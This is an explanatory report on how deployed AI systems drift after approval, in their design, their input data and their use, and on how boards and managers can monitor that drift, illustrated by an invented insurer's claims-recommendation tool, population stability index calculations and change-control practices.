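# Drift in deployed AI systems and its oversight by boards: changes in design, in data and in use

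## What can change after an AI system is approved

Organisations usually decide once whether to use an AI system. They test it, record its purpose, approve it and start using it, and the approval may then stand for years. Meanwhile the system changes, the cases it handles change, or people find new uses for its output. Engineers have long called some of these changes "drift". Boards (the directors or trustees who oversee an organisation) have to judge whether an old approval still fits what the organisation now does.

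In an invented example, an insurer buys a tool that reads each home-insurance claim and recommends either paying it or investigating it. A claims handler sees the recommendation and decides. The recommendation is a type of advisory output, which is a score, ranking, summary or recommendation that a person should weigh before deciding. The company that sells the tool is the supplier, and the insurer that uses it is the deployer. The insurer's board approved the tool after a trial on old claims.

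A year later, the supplier has replaced the tool's language model with a newer one. After a winter of storms, the queue is full of flood claims, which were rare in the trial. Handlers who used to open every file now accept most recommendations after a glance at the screen. The insurer has not reopened the approval, and its procedures did not require it to. Erpenbach (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, warns that a firm can follow every step of its process and still be overseeing something other than what it approved. In *Five signs your organization is underestimating AI risk at senior levels*, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, similarly criticizes checkpoints that come only before launch, since models, data and uses keep changing afterwards.

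### Three kinds of drift

Design drift is a change, after approval, in a system's model version, instructions, tools, data sources, thresholds or connections to other software. The supplier's new model is an example. Design drift would also occur if a manager at the insurer lowered the fraud score at which the tool recommends an investigation. Deployers can find design drift hard to see. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, a 2026 paper on products built around large language models (LLMs), lists new model versions, edited prompts and refreshed document collections as changes that can alter a product's behaviour while its visible code stays the same. It treats these separately from changes in the data.

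Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs a system receives, compared with those it was built or tested on. The flood claims are an example. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and the right answer, so that the same input now requires a different output. Suppose a court rules that the insurer's policies cover slow leaks, which the insurer had always treated as doubtful. The leak claims look just like last year's, but the right recommendation for many of them has changed from "investigate" to "pay". Both changes begin outside the tool, so this report groups concept drift with data drift instead of treating it as a fourth kind of change.

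Usage drift is a change in what the output is used for, who uses it, or how heavily they rely on it. It can happen without any change to the software. The handlers' glances are one example. Another would be a colleague in the renewals team who starts using "investigate" recommendations to decide which customers to drop. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes the usual route, in which permission for a limited use silently becomes authority for a wider one, as when staff treat a system that summarises documents as an independent check on those documents.

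Each kind of drift can occur without the others, as some notation shows. If X is the claims that arrive, Y the right answers to them, and f the rule by which the tool turns a claim into a recommendation, then data drift is a change in P(X), the frequency of each sort of claim. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability that a given claim deserves payment. Design drift is a change in f. Usage drift can leave all of these unchanged and affect only what people do with the recommendation. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring systems that make risk decisions, separates data drift from concept drift in the same way. It adds that a firm can detect data drift from the inputs alone but needs outcomes to detect concept drift. The insurer may wait months to learn whether a suspicious claim was fraudulent.

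One kind of drift can also cause another. When a model improves, claims handlers trust it more and check its output less. Claimants who work out which descriptions lead to quick payment may start writing theirs to match, which changes the input data. An insurer that finds one kind of drift therefore has some reason to look for the others, though it may not find them.

### Drift, original faults and improvements

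Drift requires a change after approval. If the tool has wrongly flagged claims from one district since its first day, it has a fault, but the fault is not drift, and even close monitoring for change would not have prevented it.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models decided whether and how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini repeated the experiment about a year later, when only one of the four original models was still available under the same name by the same route. That model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the second time the premium was about four fifths of its original size. The favouritism was a fault, present from the start and visible in all 16 of the study's model runs. The change in its size was design drift, with no data drift or usage drift, because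 the model received the same pitch both times and the simulated investor had changed nothing.

Outside an experiment, it is harder to tell drift from a fault that was present at approval. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's bulletin *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) suggests comparing a model's performance on unseen data during development with its performance on data that arrives after launch. A shortfall in the first weeks points to a fault, or to a trial that never resembled the real work. A good start followed by a decline points to drift. If the insurer ran its trial on claims from a single mild summer, a statistical comparison will show a shift on the first day, although nothing has changed since approval. That shift is better classed as a defect in the trial, because the remedy is to redo the trial.

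Drift can also be an improvement. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the change between two successive versions of a system as the probability that they choose different outcomes for the same request. Because an update may improve the system, *RADE* treats a value above zero as a reason to inspect the requests where the versions differ, not as a failure in itself. Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 settled claims through the old and new versions and finds that 40 recommendations differ, a drift of 4%. There are only two possible recommendations, so one version is right wherever they differ. The same 4% drift could mean that the update removed 20 errors on balance, if the new version is right on 30 of the 40 claims, or added 20, if it is right on only 10.

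The other kinds of drift can also improve results. A run of simple claims is data drift, and will probably raise the tool's accuracy. Handlers who rely more on a tool that is more accurate than their own judgement may make fewer mistakes, though they may not notice when it is wrong.

### An unsettled vocabulary

"Data drift" and "concept drift" are established terms. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn from work with Swedish companies and public agencies, defines both in its glossary much as above. "Design drift" and "usage drift" are only convenient labels for changes that other writers describe under various names. Facchini, for instance, divides what this report calls design drift into two kinds. "Version drift" covers changes to how a supplier delivers an unchanged model, such as new safety filters or default settings. "Product drift" covers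 the replacement or removal of the model itself.

The terms for changes in use are even less established. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the field's common terminology "nascent". It quotes a workshop attendee who asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning the way users change their behaviour as they use a system, which is close to usage drift. Facchini also notes that older research on information systems used "drift" to mean the unexpected results of people and systems interacting, so the usage sense is in one way a return to that earlier meaning.

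The term "model drift" is the most likely to cause confusion because sources define it differently. The Wisconsin bulletin defines it as a decline in performance caused by differences between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use, so the term covers data drift only when performance gets worse. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, uses the term for suppliers' unannounced updates. In its example, a travel assistant that has reliably listed non-stop flights first sometimes stops doing so after such an update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups unannounced supplier updates, shifting inputs and the loss of quality that very long prompts can cause as "model drift failures". A director who hears from management that there has been "no model drift" should ask which of these management has checked for.

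Some lists are much broader. Futurium's *From Model Drift to Governance Drift*, a user's contribution to the EU's Apply AI Alliance site and not a statement of Commission policy, proposes six "drift domains", which are sorted below.

| Drift domain | What changes | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Models, data distributions, optimisation behaviour | Design and data |
| Human judgement | Decision criteria and assumptions | Usage, or concept drift if the criteria for a right answer change |
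| Boundary | The limits on intended use, which erode | Usage |
| Institutional | Interpretation and working practice | Mostly usage |
| Semantic | The shared meaning of key terms | Concept drift, where the term defines the right answer |
| Interaction | The split of responsibility between people and AI | Usage |

The six domains don't fit neatly into the three kinds of change. If managers at the insurer gradually come to mean something different by "suspicious claim", the correct answers change, which is concept drift. But if "oversight" loses its meaning, none of the three kinds quite covers it. Still, most of the six domains concern people, and the only technical one combines design and data, which need different remedies.

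*AI Drift Is Already Inside Your Workforce Systems*, a trade article by David Rice in People Managing People, divides drift differently, into four forms. "Decision authority drift" is usage drift: a tool that an employer brought in to rank job candidates begins, in effect, to eliminate them. "Output drift", in which recommendations move away from their old pattern, and "fairness drift", in which results for protected groups diverge, are symptoms that could be caused by new data, a new definition of a good candidate or a new model. "Governance drift", the gap between what a policy describes and what the system does, can follow from drift in design, data or use if nobody updates the policy. A list of symptoms is useful for deciding what to measure, but the division by cause works better for deciding what to repair.

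### The board, management and the baseline

A board approves the use of a system, or approves the policy under which others may do so. It questions management and holds it to account for the answers, but does not run the system. The Wisconsin bulletin follows this usual division, under which senior management is expected to be responsible for developing, implementing and monitoring an insurer's AI programme, and to answer for it to the board or a board committee. Corporate Board Member's *AI Trust Is A Board-Level Issue*, a practitioner's article for directors, gives an example. Management should sort AI decisions by how much harm they could do. The board need not design the categories, but it should insist that they exist and challenge how management defined them.

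At the insurer, managers record which model version is running, sample the handlers' decisions and set the fraud threshold. Directors do none of this, though their legal duties of oversight may require other things of them. They might reasonably ask who can switch the tool off, and whether that person can act without a board meeting. They can also agree with management on re-approval triggers, which are events fixed in advance that require a new decision on whether the organisation may use the system. Erpenbach suggests that significant model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other work processes should all be possible grounds for reopening an approval.

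Corporate Board Member recommends that directors ask what has changed in a system rather than whether they approved it. To answer that, the organisation needs a baseline, which is a record of the system's scope, performance and manner of use at approval, against which it can measure later change. For the insurer, the scope would include the types of claim covered, the model version, the thresholds and the rule that a handler makes the decision. The performance record would show how often recommendations were right on a fixed set of old claims. The insurer should keep those claims so that it can run them again, along with a description of the claims that were arriving at approval.

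Manner of use is the part of the record most easily left out. This part would cover who saw the recommendations and what they did with them, including the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that the human decision-maker rejects or changes. Jönsson and colleagues count override rates among the core signals of whether an application delivers value. A falling override rate is ambiguous on its own, because the tool may have improved or handlers may have stopped reading the files. The catch rate, the share of the system's wrong recommendations that human reviewers correct, helps to distinguish the two, but somebody has to re-examine a sample of claims to obtain it. Many organisations may have no such record. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the NIST workshops were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they pointed to the need for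 agreed limits on deviation that would trigger a review.

### Three views of which change matters most

One view gives priority to changes in the data. Conditions can change even if the model does not, so the organisation should compare new inputs with old ones, usually by statistical test, and act when the gap grows. *Update Opacity* (2026) similarly defines drift as occurring when the inputs, or their relation to the outputs, depart from the conditions under which developers built the model. A second view prioritises changes in the system, because suppliers alter and retire models on their own schedule. Facchini therefore wants a version record with every model response and a new audit when the model changes. A third view prioritises changes in use. Erpenbach argues that a tool introduced to support a decision can in effect make it when people defer to its output, and comparing inputs or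 model versions may not reveal this.

These views can all be accurate descriptions, since all three changes can happen at the same insurer in the same year. But they compete for attention and money, and they differ on matters of fact. Monitoring the data or the system is most useful if a measured change is a reasonably good sign of worse results. If most such changes are harmless, monitoring will produce many alarms and little protection. The case for watching use depends heavily on whether handlers come to rely more on the tool's advice over time. They might instead grow more sceptical as they see its mistakes, or they might have deferred to it from the first week, which would be a fault in the original set-up rather than drift.

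Dependency risk is the harm an organisation would suffer if an AI system failed, changed or was withdrawn, given what the organisation could still do without the system. An insurer with enough experienced claims handlers can switch the tool off after a bad update with little disruption. If it has let those handlers go, it may have to keep using a tool it no longer trusts, which makes the supplier's next change matter far more.

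The views also differ on what to report to the board. Someone worried about data would report breaches of agreed limits, and someone worried about the system would report significant updates. Someone worried about use would report who now relies on the tool and for which decisions, which managers can find out only by looking at how people work.

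## The view that drift is a change in the data

A trained model summarises the cases it learned from, and it stays the same when new cases differ from them. People who treat drift as a statistical matter start from this mismatch. Their argument appeals to supervisors because an organisation can inspect inputs as they arrive, often long before it learns how its decisions turned out.

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, states the argument formally. An organisation accepts a system when its measured behaviour on a set of test cases falls within agreed limits. The real cases come from a distribution that changes over time. A system that was within the limits at approval can therefore move outside them even if nobody has changed the code, the model or the instructions. Alenezi treats staying within the limits as a condition to maintain after approval.

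Banks have long worked this way with credit scorecards, which estimate the probability that a borrower will default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%. The bank must wait 12 months to see whether about five of them default. In the meantime, it can compare its new customers with the people whose records it used to build the scorecard. A large difference is a reason to doubt the predictions before any of them has failed. Many banking supervisors require the two populations to resemble each other, according to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023). The home insurer is in much the same position because it waits a long time for findings of fraud.

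### From early learning programs to a common definition

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits Schlimmer and Granger with the term "concept drift". They introduced it in 1986 with STAGGER, a program that learned from noisy examples as they came in. By 1996 Widmer and Kubat had developed FLORA, a family of programs that learned only from a sliding window of recent examples. A short window let the program adapt quickly but made it less accurate in stable periods, so one version adjusted the window's length based on its own accuracy.

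Interest in drift rose around 1998, again around 2004, and again from 2007 as streams of data grew. By then, researchers in separate fields were inventing similar methods under different names. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, brought this work under one definition: drift has occurred between two dates if the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, P(X, Y), differs between them. Much of the work they surveyed aimed to build models that adapt by themselves. An insurer will usually want only the methods that detect drift, because a tool that changes itself will soon differ from the one the board approved.

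### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution can change in several ways, which statisticians name by the part that changes. In covariate shift, the purest form of data drift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The winter's flood claims are an example if each claim deserves the same answer as it would have before. The tool may handle these claims well or badly, depending on how much it learned about floods.

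In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the appearance of each class of claim, stays the same. Suppose hard times lead more policyholders to commit fraud, and the number of claims that deserve investigation rises from 20 in every 1,000 to 60. Both before and after the change, half of fraudulent claims and a tenth of honest claims lack a receipt. Before the change, 108 claims in 1,000 lacked a receipt, and 10 of those (9%) deserved investigation. Afterwards, 124 lack a receipt, and 30 of those (24%) deserve investigation. A monitor that tracks missing receipts could easily fail to detect this change, because the share of claims without a receipt has risen by less than two percentage points.

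Concept drift, as after the court's ruling on slow leaks, changes P(Y|X) and may leave P(X) exactly as it was.

As the receipts show, label shift usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), so it involves both data drift and concept drift. In 2010 Žliobaitė argued that the distinction between changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers had little practical importance. The later survey, which Žliobaitė co-wrote, gives the distinction more weight, on the grounds that the model needs adapting only when a change affects the right decision. The survey's position suits an insurer better, because the distinction also determines which changes the insurer can detect without waiting for outcomes.

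Drift also varies in timing. The court's ruling changes the data suddenly, while repair prices rise gradually. Winter storms recur, but Žliobaitė does not count seasons that follow a known schedule as drift. A single bizarre claim is an outlier and requires no change to the model.

### How monitoring works, step by step

The insurer first chooses a reference window, a set of past claims that represents normal conditions. The baseline recorded at approval is the obvious choice. The insurer then chooses a current window, such as the past month's claims, which moves forward as new claims arrive. Choosing the windows involves judgement. A firm with seasonal business, for instance, would do better to compare January with January than with a summer trial.

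Next, the insurer picks a feature, a recorded property of each claim such as its size or type, and calculates the distance between the two windows on that feature as a single number. If the number is above a threshold that the insurer fixed in advance, it counts as an alarm.

An alarm should lead to an investigation before a repair. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that these measures cannot distinguish a real change in customers from a change in how somebody records them. In their example, a new lender enters the market and runs credit checks on everyone for marketing. Each check counts as a credit enquiry, so a scorecard that treats frequent enquiries as a warning sign now rates the whole population as riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. The right response is to correct the feature. When a change in customers is real, the insurer might send unfamiliar claims straight to handlers or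 have the supplier retrain the model. Retraining makes the model fit current conditions again, but *Update Opacity* points out that it can also undo what users have learned about when to trust the system. The next view concerns such changes in the system.

### The population stability index

The most widely used distance in credit risk is the population stability index, or PSI. The insurer sorts claims into categories and records the share of claims in each, e at baseline and a now. Then

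PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e),

where the sum runs over all the categories. If a category has grown, both factors are positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative, so every change adds to the total. Two identical distributions score zero.

Suppose 50% of the insurer's claims were small at baseline, 30% medium and 20% large. After the storms, 35% are small, 35% medium and 30% large.

| Claim size | Baseline (e) | Now (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Contribution |
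|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |

The contributions add up to about 0.102, and more than half of the total comes from the fall in small claims. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. The insurer's PSI is just inside the middle band.

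Potgieter and colleagues trace these thresholds to an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who did not base them on a statistical test. In a doctoral dissertation, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that firms use the thresholds without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes. The thresholds also vary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the top one at 0.2.

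The main defect of Lewis's thresholds is that they ignore the number of cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases spread over ten equally likely categories, with no change in the underlying population. The PSI reached 0.25, the threshold for rebuilding the model, in about 24% of samples. They then introduced a real change, equivalent to a true PSI of 0.10. The PSI reached the rebuilding threshold in 55% of samples of 50 cases, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. Under Lewis's thresholds, a change of that size calls only for a closer look, so the larger samples gave the better result. A small lender and a large one facing the same change could therefore get different advice.

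*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) corrects the PSI for sample size, building on a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. If n is the number of reference cases and m the number of current ones, nm/(n + m) × PSI follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. With three categories and a 5% rate of false alarms, the threshold is 5.99. The insurer's PSI of 0.102 can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the number of claims. With 100 claims in each window, the result is 50 × 0.102, or about 5.1, which chance could explain. With 1,000 in each, it is about 51, which chance could not plausibly explain.

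Some analysts misapply the formula by multiplying the PSI by m alone, which is correct only when the baseline shares are known exactly. Ba calculates that with five categories and equal windows, this shortcut raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%. The insurer with 100 claims in each window would get 10.2 instead of 5.1 and raise an alarm. Potgieter and colleagues nonetheless treat the baseline as fixed, because a bank's old and new samples often overlap and the two-sample formula assumes they are independent. Whoever reports a PSI ought to be able to explain this choice, which depends on the data.

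Large samples create the opposite problem, because a test on a million cases will find almost any difference statistically significant, however trivial. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore see some merit in rules of thumb, though they are hard to justify statistically. Potgieter and colleagues propose that managers first decide how much movement they can tolerate, for example five percentage points in any category, and then test whether the real movement exceeds that limit. This seems the most useful proposal for a board, because directors can debate whether five points is too many, but few could debate a PSI of 0.25. Somebody must still know how much movement would make the tool unreliable.

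Rare categories also need care. Suppose flood claims made up 0.5% of the trial and now make up 8% of the queue. That category alone adds about 0.21 to the PSI. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such category can dominate the index and set off a false alarm, though an insurer would probably want the alarm if its tool had been tried on very few flood claims. If the trial contained no flood claims at all, the formula would divide by zero. Ba recommends using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead in that case, because it remains defined when a category is empty.

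Finally, an insurer that watches 20 independent features, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a period when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% by 20 lowers that chance but misses many real changes. Ba prefers the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the features by the strength of the evidence for change and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It catches more real changes but raises a few more false alarms.

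### A two-sample test and an error-rate detector

The PSI requires categories, so the insurer has to decide where a small claim ends and a medium one begins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works without categories for anything measured on a scale. For every possible amount, it compares the share of baseline claims at or below that amount with the share of current claims at or below it, then finds the largest gap. In the example, 50% of the baseline claims were small and 35% are now, so the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points. With 200 claims in each window, the test raises an alarm at about 13.6 points. With 100 in each, the threshold rises to about 19 points, so a gap of 15 would not trigger an alarm.

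*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with the PSI and three other detectors over 30 simulated days in which nothing changed, using a standard dataset on personal incomes. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 cases a day, on an average of 1.6 days at 200 cases, and on almost none at 300 or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised alarms on less than one day on average at every sample size. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should raise one or two alarms in 30 days by chance, so other firms should not count on so few. A low number of false alarms also does not prove that a detector works well. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the other detectors, raised almost no alarms when nothing changed and only slightly more when Singh introduced real drift.

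Another family of detectors tracks the model's errors rather than its inputs. Gama and colleagues describe one based on factory control charts. After each case with a known outcome, it updates the model's error rate p and the standard deviation of that rate, √(p(1 − p)/i), where i is the number of cases so far. It records both values when their sum is at its lowest. It gives a warning when the current sum exceeds the recorded error rate by two recorded standard deviations, and an alarm when the sum exceeds it by three.

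Suppose the insurer's tool has been wrong on 10% of its first 400 claims. The standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, so the warning line is 13% and the alarm line 14.5%. If the tool then starts to get 20% of claims wrong, the warning comes after about 75 more claims and the alarm after about 180. This detector responds to worse results whatever caused them, including concept drift and a bad update from the supplier, but it can only count claims for which the right answer is known.

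### Monitoring free text

A scorecard receives a few dozen numbers and categories, whereas the insurer's tool receives letters, emails and handlers' notes. A PSI doesn't work on raw text, so the monitor must first convert the text into numbers or categories.

One method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings receive similar numbers. The monitor can then measure how far new texts are from old ones. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. It compares each incoming prompt with a fixed set of "anchor" texts that represent wanted and unwanted patterns, and sorts the prompt into one of three bands: aligned, neutral or deviating. The thresholds are given to three decimal places, but they come from a test on 100 artificial prompts, which is a weak basis for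 them, much as Lewis's example was for the PSI. The anchors also become outdated as users change, so the method revises them when people mark alerts as right or wrong.

Another method tracks the mix of topics. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a Microsoft system for an office assistant with hundreds of millions of users whose messages the developers may not read. A language model labels each session on 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent, the tone and the length of answer wanted. Only the labels leave the protected environment. The system adds them up daily and measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between real use and the developers' test set. Because a raw distance means little to most readers, the system converts each distance into a score, where 1 means identical and 0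 means no closer than a random reshuffle. When real use diverges from the test set, the system generates artificial queries that match the new mix, and the developers test on those.

This method would show the insurer that flood letters had gone from rare to common, and would supply flood letters to test the tool on. The labelling is a weak point because it depends on a language model. If that model changes, the topic mix may appear to shift even though customers are writing as before.

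The third method keeps the questions fixed. Alenezi recommends a "golden set" of test cases with agreed measures and thresholds, which the organisation reruns throughout the system's life. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, repeats each query. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measurements of the answers and the PSI to categories. *Evaluation Blindness* suggests watching the length of a system's outputs and their similarity to earlier ones, because software that counts only failed requests will not detect when answers get worse but remain fluent.

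Fixed questions cannot reveal data drift, since the inputs never change. If the answers change by more than chance would explain, the system has changed, so this is mainly a check for design drift. The golden set can reveal concept drift only if experts keep its answer key current. After the court's ruling, the tool would keep giving last year's answers about slow leaks and getting full marks for them until somebody corrected the key.

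### Concept drift and late outcomes

The same difficulty affects every method that looks only at inputs, as supporters of statistical monitoring acknowledge. Gama and colleagues write that real concept drift is "not visible from the input data distribution". If the same mix of claims arrives before and after the ruling, anything the insurer calculates from the claims alone will also have the same distribution, whether it is a PSI, an embedding distance or the tool's own confidence. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, proves that under pure concept drift, no combination of scores calculated from inputs alone can detect the drift better than chance.

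However, concept drift often occurs alongside a shift in the inputs. After the court's ruling, lawyers may advertise for clients with slow leaks, and more leak claims may arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites benchmark tests in which detectors without access to outcomes could find concept drift only when the inputs also shifted. Even if the insurer's monitor detected the rise in leak claims, someone would still have to discover that the right answer had changed. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) adapt control charts to work without outcomes and report better detection than earlier methods. This is useful progress, but the theorem still applies, so their method must depend on changes that leave some trace in the data available to it.

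The remedy in principle is to watch outcomes, but they arrive late. Many methods assume that the right answer arrives together with the case, which *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes as "rarely satisfied in production systems". Suppose the insurer learns the right answer to 30 claims a week, six months after each one arrives. If the ruling doubles the tool's error rate from 10% to 20%, the detector described above needs about 180 post-ruling outcomes, or six weeks' worth, so it raises an alarm about seven and a half months after the ruling. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, a study of a real financial system, also considers the delay in putting a retrained model into service, during which the old one stays in use.

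*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives the right answer for each case an arrival time, which may be infinite because some outcomes never become known. At the insurer, the missing answers would mostly be for claims the tool recommended paying, because the insurer finds most fraud by investigating and investigates mainly the claims the tool flags. If the tool recommends paying claims that involve a new kind of fraud, the insurer pays them and doesn't check them again, and the error rate may even seem to improve.

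The insurer could partly get round this by having experienced handlers re-examine a small random sample of new claims every week, including those the tool recommended paying, which would produce some right answers within days. It could also test the tool against changes that have not happened yet. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) build a simulated population from real survey data, weaken one cause-and-effect relation in it step by step, and record the point at which a model's performance falls below an acceptable level. They report that this exposes weaknesses that standard monitors do not show. The simulation can only test changes that somebody has thought of. Court rulings are public, however, and if the insurer's lawyers talk to the people running the tool, those people would learn of a ruling on the day, months before any detector picked up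 its effects.

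## The view that drift is a change in the system

Many auditors and product regulators look first for changes in the tool, whereas statistical monitoring treats the tool as fixed and looks for changes in the claims. An approval is based on tests of one configuration, meaning a particular model with its instructions, settings and connections. If anyone changes any of these, the organisation is running a configuration that nobody has approved. On this view, drift is a failure of change control, the practice of recording, testing and authorising changes before they take effect.

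The case for this view is strongest where design drift differs from data drift. Someone decides to replace a model on a particular date, so the supplier or the insurer can test the new model before it handles any claims, and can go back to the old one if it performs poorly. Neither option exists for a stormy winter, which nobody chooses. A new model also handles every claim from the moment it goes live, whereas flood claims are only part of the queue. The trial results are weak evidence about a version that was not tested in the trial, and even a model that keeps its name can change, as Facchini found.

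European product law adopts a version of this argument. Under Recital 128 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system should count as a new system and undergo a new assessment when its purpose changes or when some other change may affect its compliance with the Act. The condition about compliance is important because even correcting a spelling mistake in the tool's instructions produces a configuration that nobody approved, so anyone who holds this view has to decide which changes count.

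### What can change, and who can see it

Many AI products consist of one company's language model inside another company's software, so three organisations may be able to alter what the handlers see. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight. Changes to oversight overlap with usage drift. At the insurer, the other three layers are roughly as follows.

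| What changes | Example | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier moves to a newer language model | The model's developer and the supplier; the insurer if the supplier discloses it |
| System instructions | A new sentence asks for caution over water damage | Whoever writes the instructions, often only the supplier |
| Retrieval sources | New policy wordings enter the collection that the tool searches | Whoever maintains the collection, often the insurer's own staff |
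| Tools and permissions | The tool gains the ability to request repair quotes | The supplier, and the insurer's IT administrators if they must grant access |
| Safety filters | A filter starts to block photographs of injuries | The developer or the supplier; handlers notice only that something is missing |
| Thresholds | A manager lowers the fraud score that leads to an investigation | The manager, and anyone who reads the settings log |
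| Links to other software | A weather database starts to report rainfall in different units | The insurer's IT department; the tool's supplier may not know |

The insurer is least able to see changes to the model and the filters, which can affect every claim. It can see more of the other changes, but not all in one place. The manager who lowers the threshold, the clerk who uploads policy wordings and the administrator who grants permissions may never tell each other what they have changed.

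Suppliers also try out new versions on live users. Schnurr describes tests in which a provider sends randomly selected users the output of an updated model and compares the results with those of the current one. Two handlers at the same insurer could then be using different versions of the model. Some providers ask users to opt in, but a handler's opting in does not mean the insurer has approved the change.

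### How small changes add up

Most organisations set a threshold below which a change needs no review. Suppose the insurer compares each version of the tool with the one before it and reviews any update that lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point. Twelve monthly updates that each lower accuracy by exactly one point would take it from 90% to 78% without a review.

The recommendations can change more than the accuracy does. Suppose the threshold is a change in 5% of recommendations, and each of the 12 updates changes 4%. If no claim's recommendation changes twice, 48% end up different from those of the approved version. If each update reverses a random 4%, some recommendations change back, and about 32% end up different. Real updates are not random, and later ones may undo earlier ones, so the result could be anywhere between zero and 48%. To find the actual share, the insurer must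 compare the current version with the approved one. It can do this without the old model if it kept that model's answers.

Small changes to different parts can also combine. A slightly lower fraud threshold might send a few more claims for investigation, and so might a new instruction about water damage. If the owner of each change tests it without the other, both changes can pass, yet together they might flag most leak claims.

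The parts may even belong to separate systems. In Schnurr's hypothetical case, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk. A second system takes that score into account when it suggests anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alert on the ward. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The same score now means something slightly different, so the alert system may get worse although nobody has changed it. For the alert system this is data drift, which a monitor on its inputs might detect, but the explanation is in another supplier's change log. An organisation with linked systems therefore has good reason to monitor both the inputs and changes to the systems.

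### Controls before and after an update

Change control begins with an inventory, which forms the design part of the baseline. For each system, the organisation records the current state of every item in the table above, who can alter it, and which decisions or other systems depend on the system's output.

The insurer's next step is to keep whatever it can unchanged. Suppliers of language models often offer both a dated version and a label that always points to the newest version. An insurer that chooses the dated version should get a new model only when it asks for one. But the filters and default settings around the model may change, and the arrangement lasts only until the supplier withdraws that version.

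When an update is due, the insurer runs a regression test, which repeats old tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The insurer runs a fixed set of claims through the current version and saves the answers, then does the same with the new version, keeping everything else constant. It should also run the current version twice to measure chance variation. If those two runs disagree on 1% of claims, a 1% difference between versions is little evidence that the update changed anything.

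The insurer then looks at the claims on which the versions differ. In the earlier example there were 40 of these in 1,000, and the new version was right on 30. If neither version were better, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about once in 900 tests, so the improvement is probably real. But suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims are for leaks. The old version got 45 of these right, and all ten of the new version's fresh mistakes are on leak claims. Accuracy on leaks has fallen from 90% to 70%, while overall accuracy has risen by two points, so the new version would still pass a test based only on the average. The insurer needs a limit for each type of claim it cares about, and perhaps another on the number of fresh mistakes, since handlers have learned to expect the old ones.

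The test should run again once the update is live, because the supplier's test environment may have different filters or connections from the real one.

A staged release limits the damage from anything the test missed. At first the new version runs beside the old one, and handlers see only the old version's recommendations. The new version then takes over a small share of the work, say 100 of the 2,000 claims that arrive in a week. Experienced handlers re-examine those 100, because the true outcomes won't be known for months. If the tool normally gets 10% wrong, they should find about 10 errors. Finding 20 would be a clear warning, but 12 could easily be chance, so a short staged release will catch a serious fault but probably miss a slight one.

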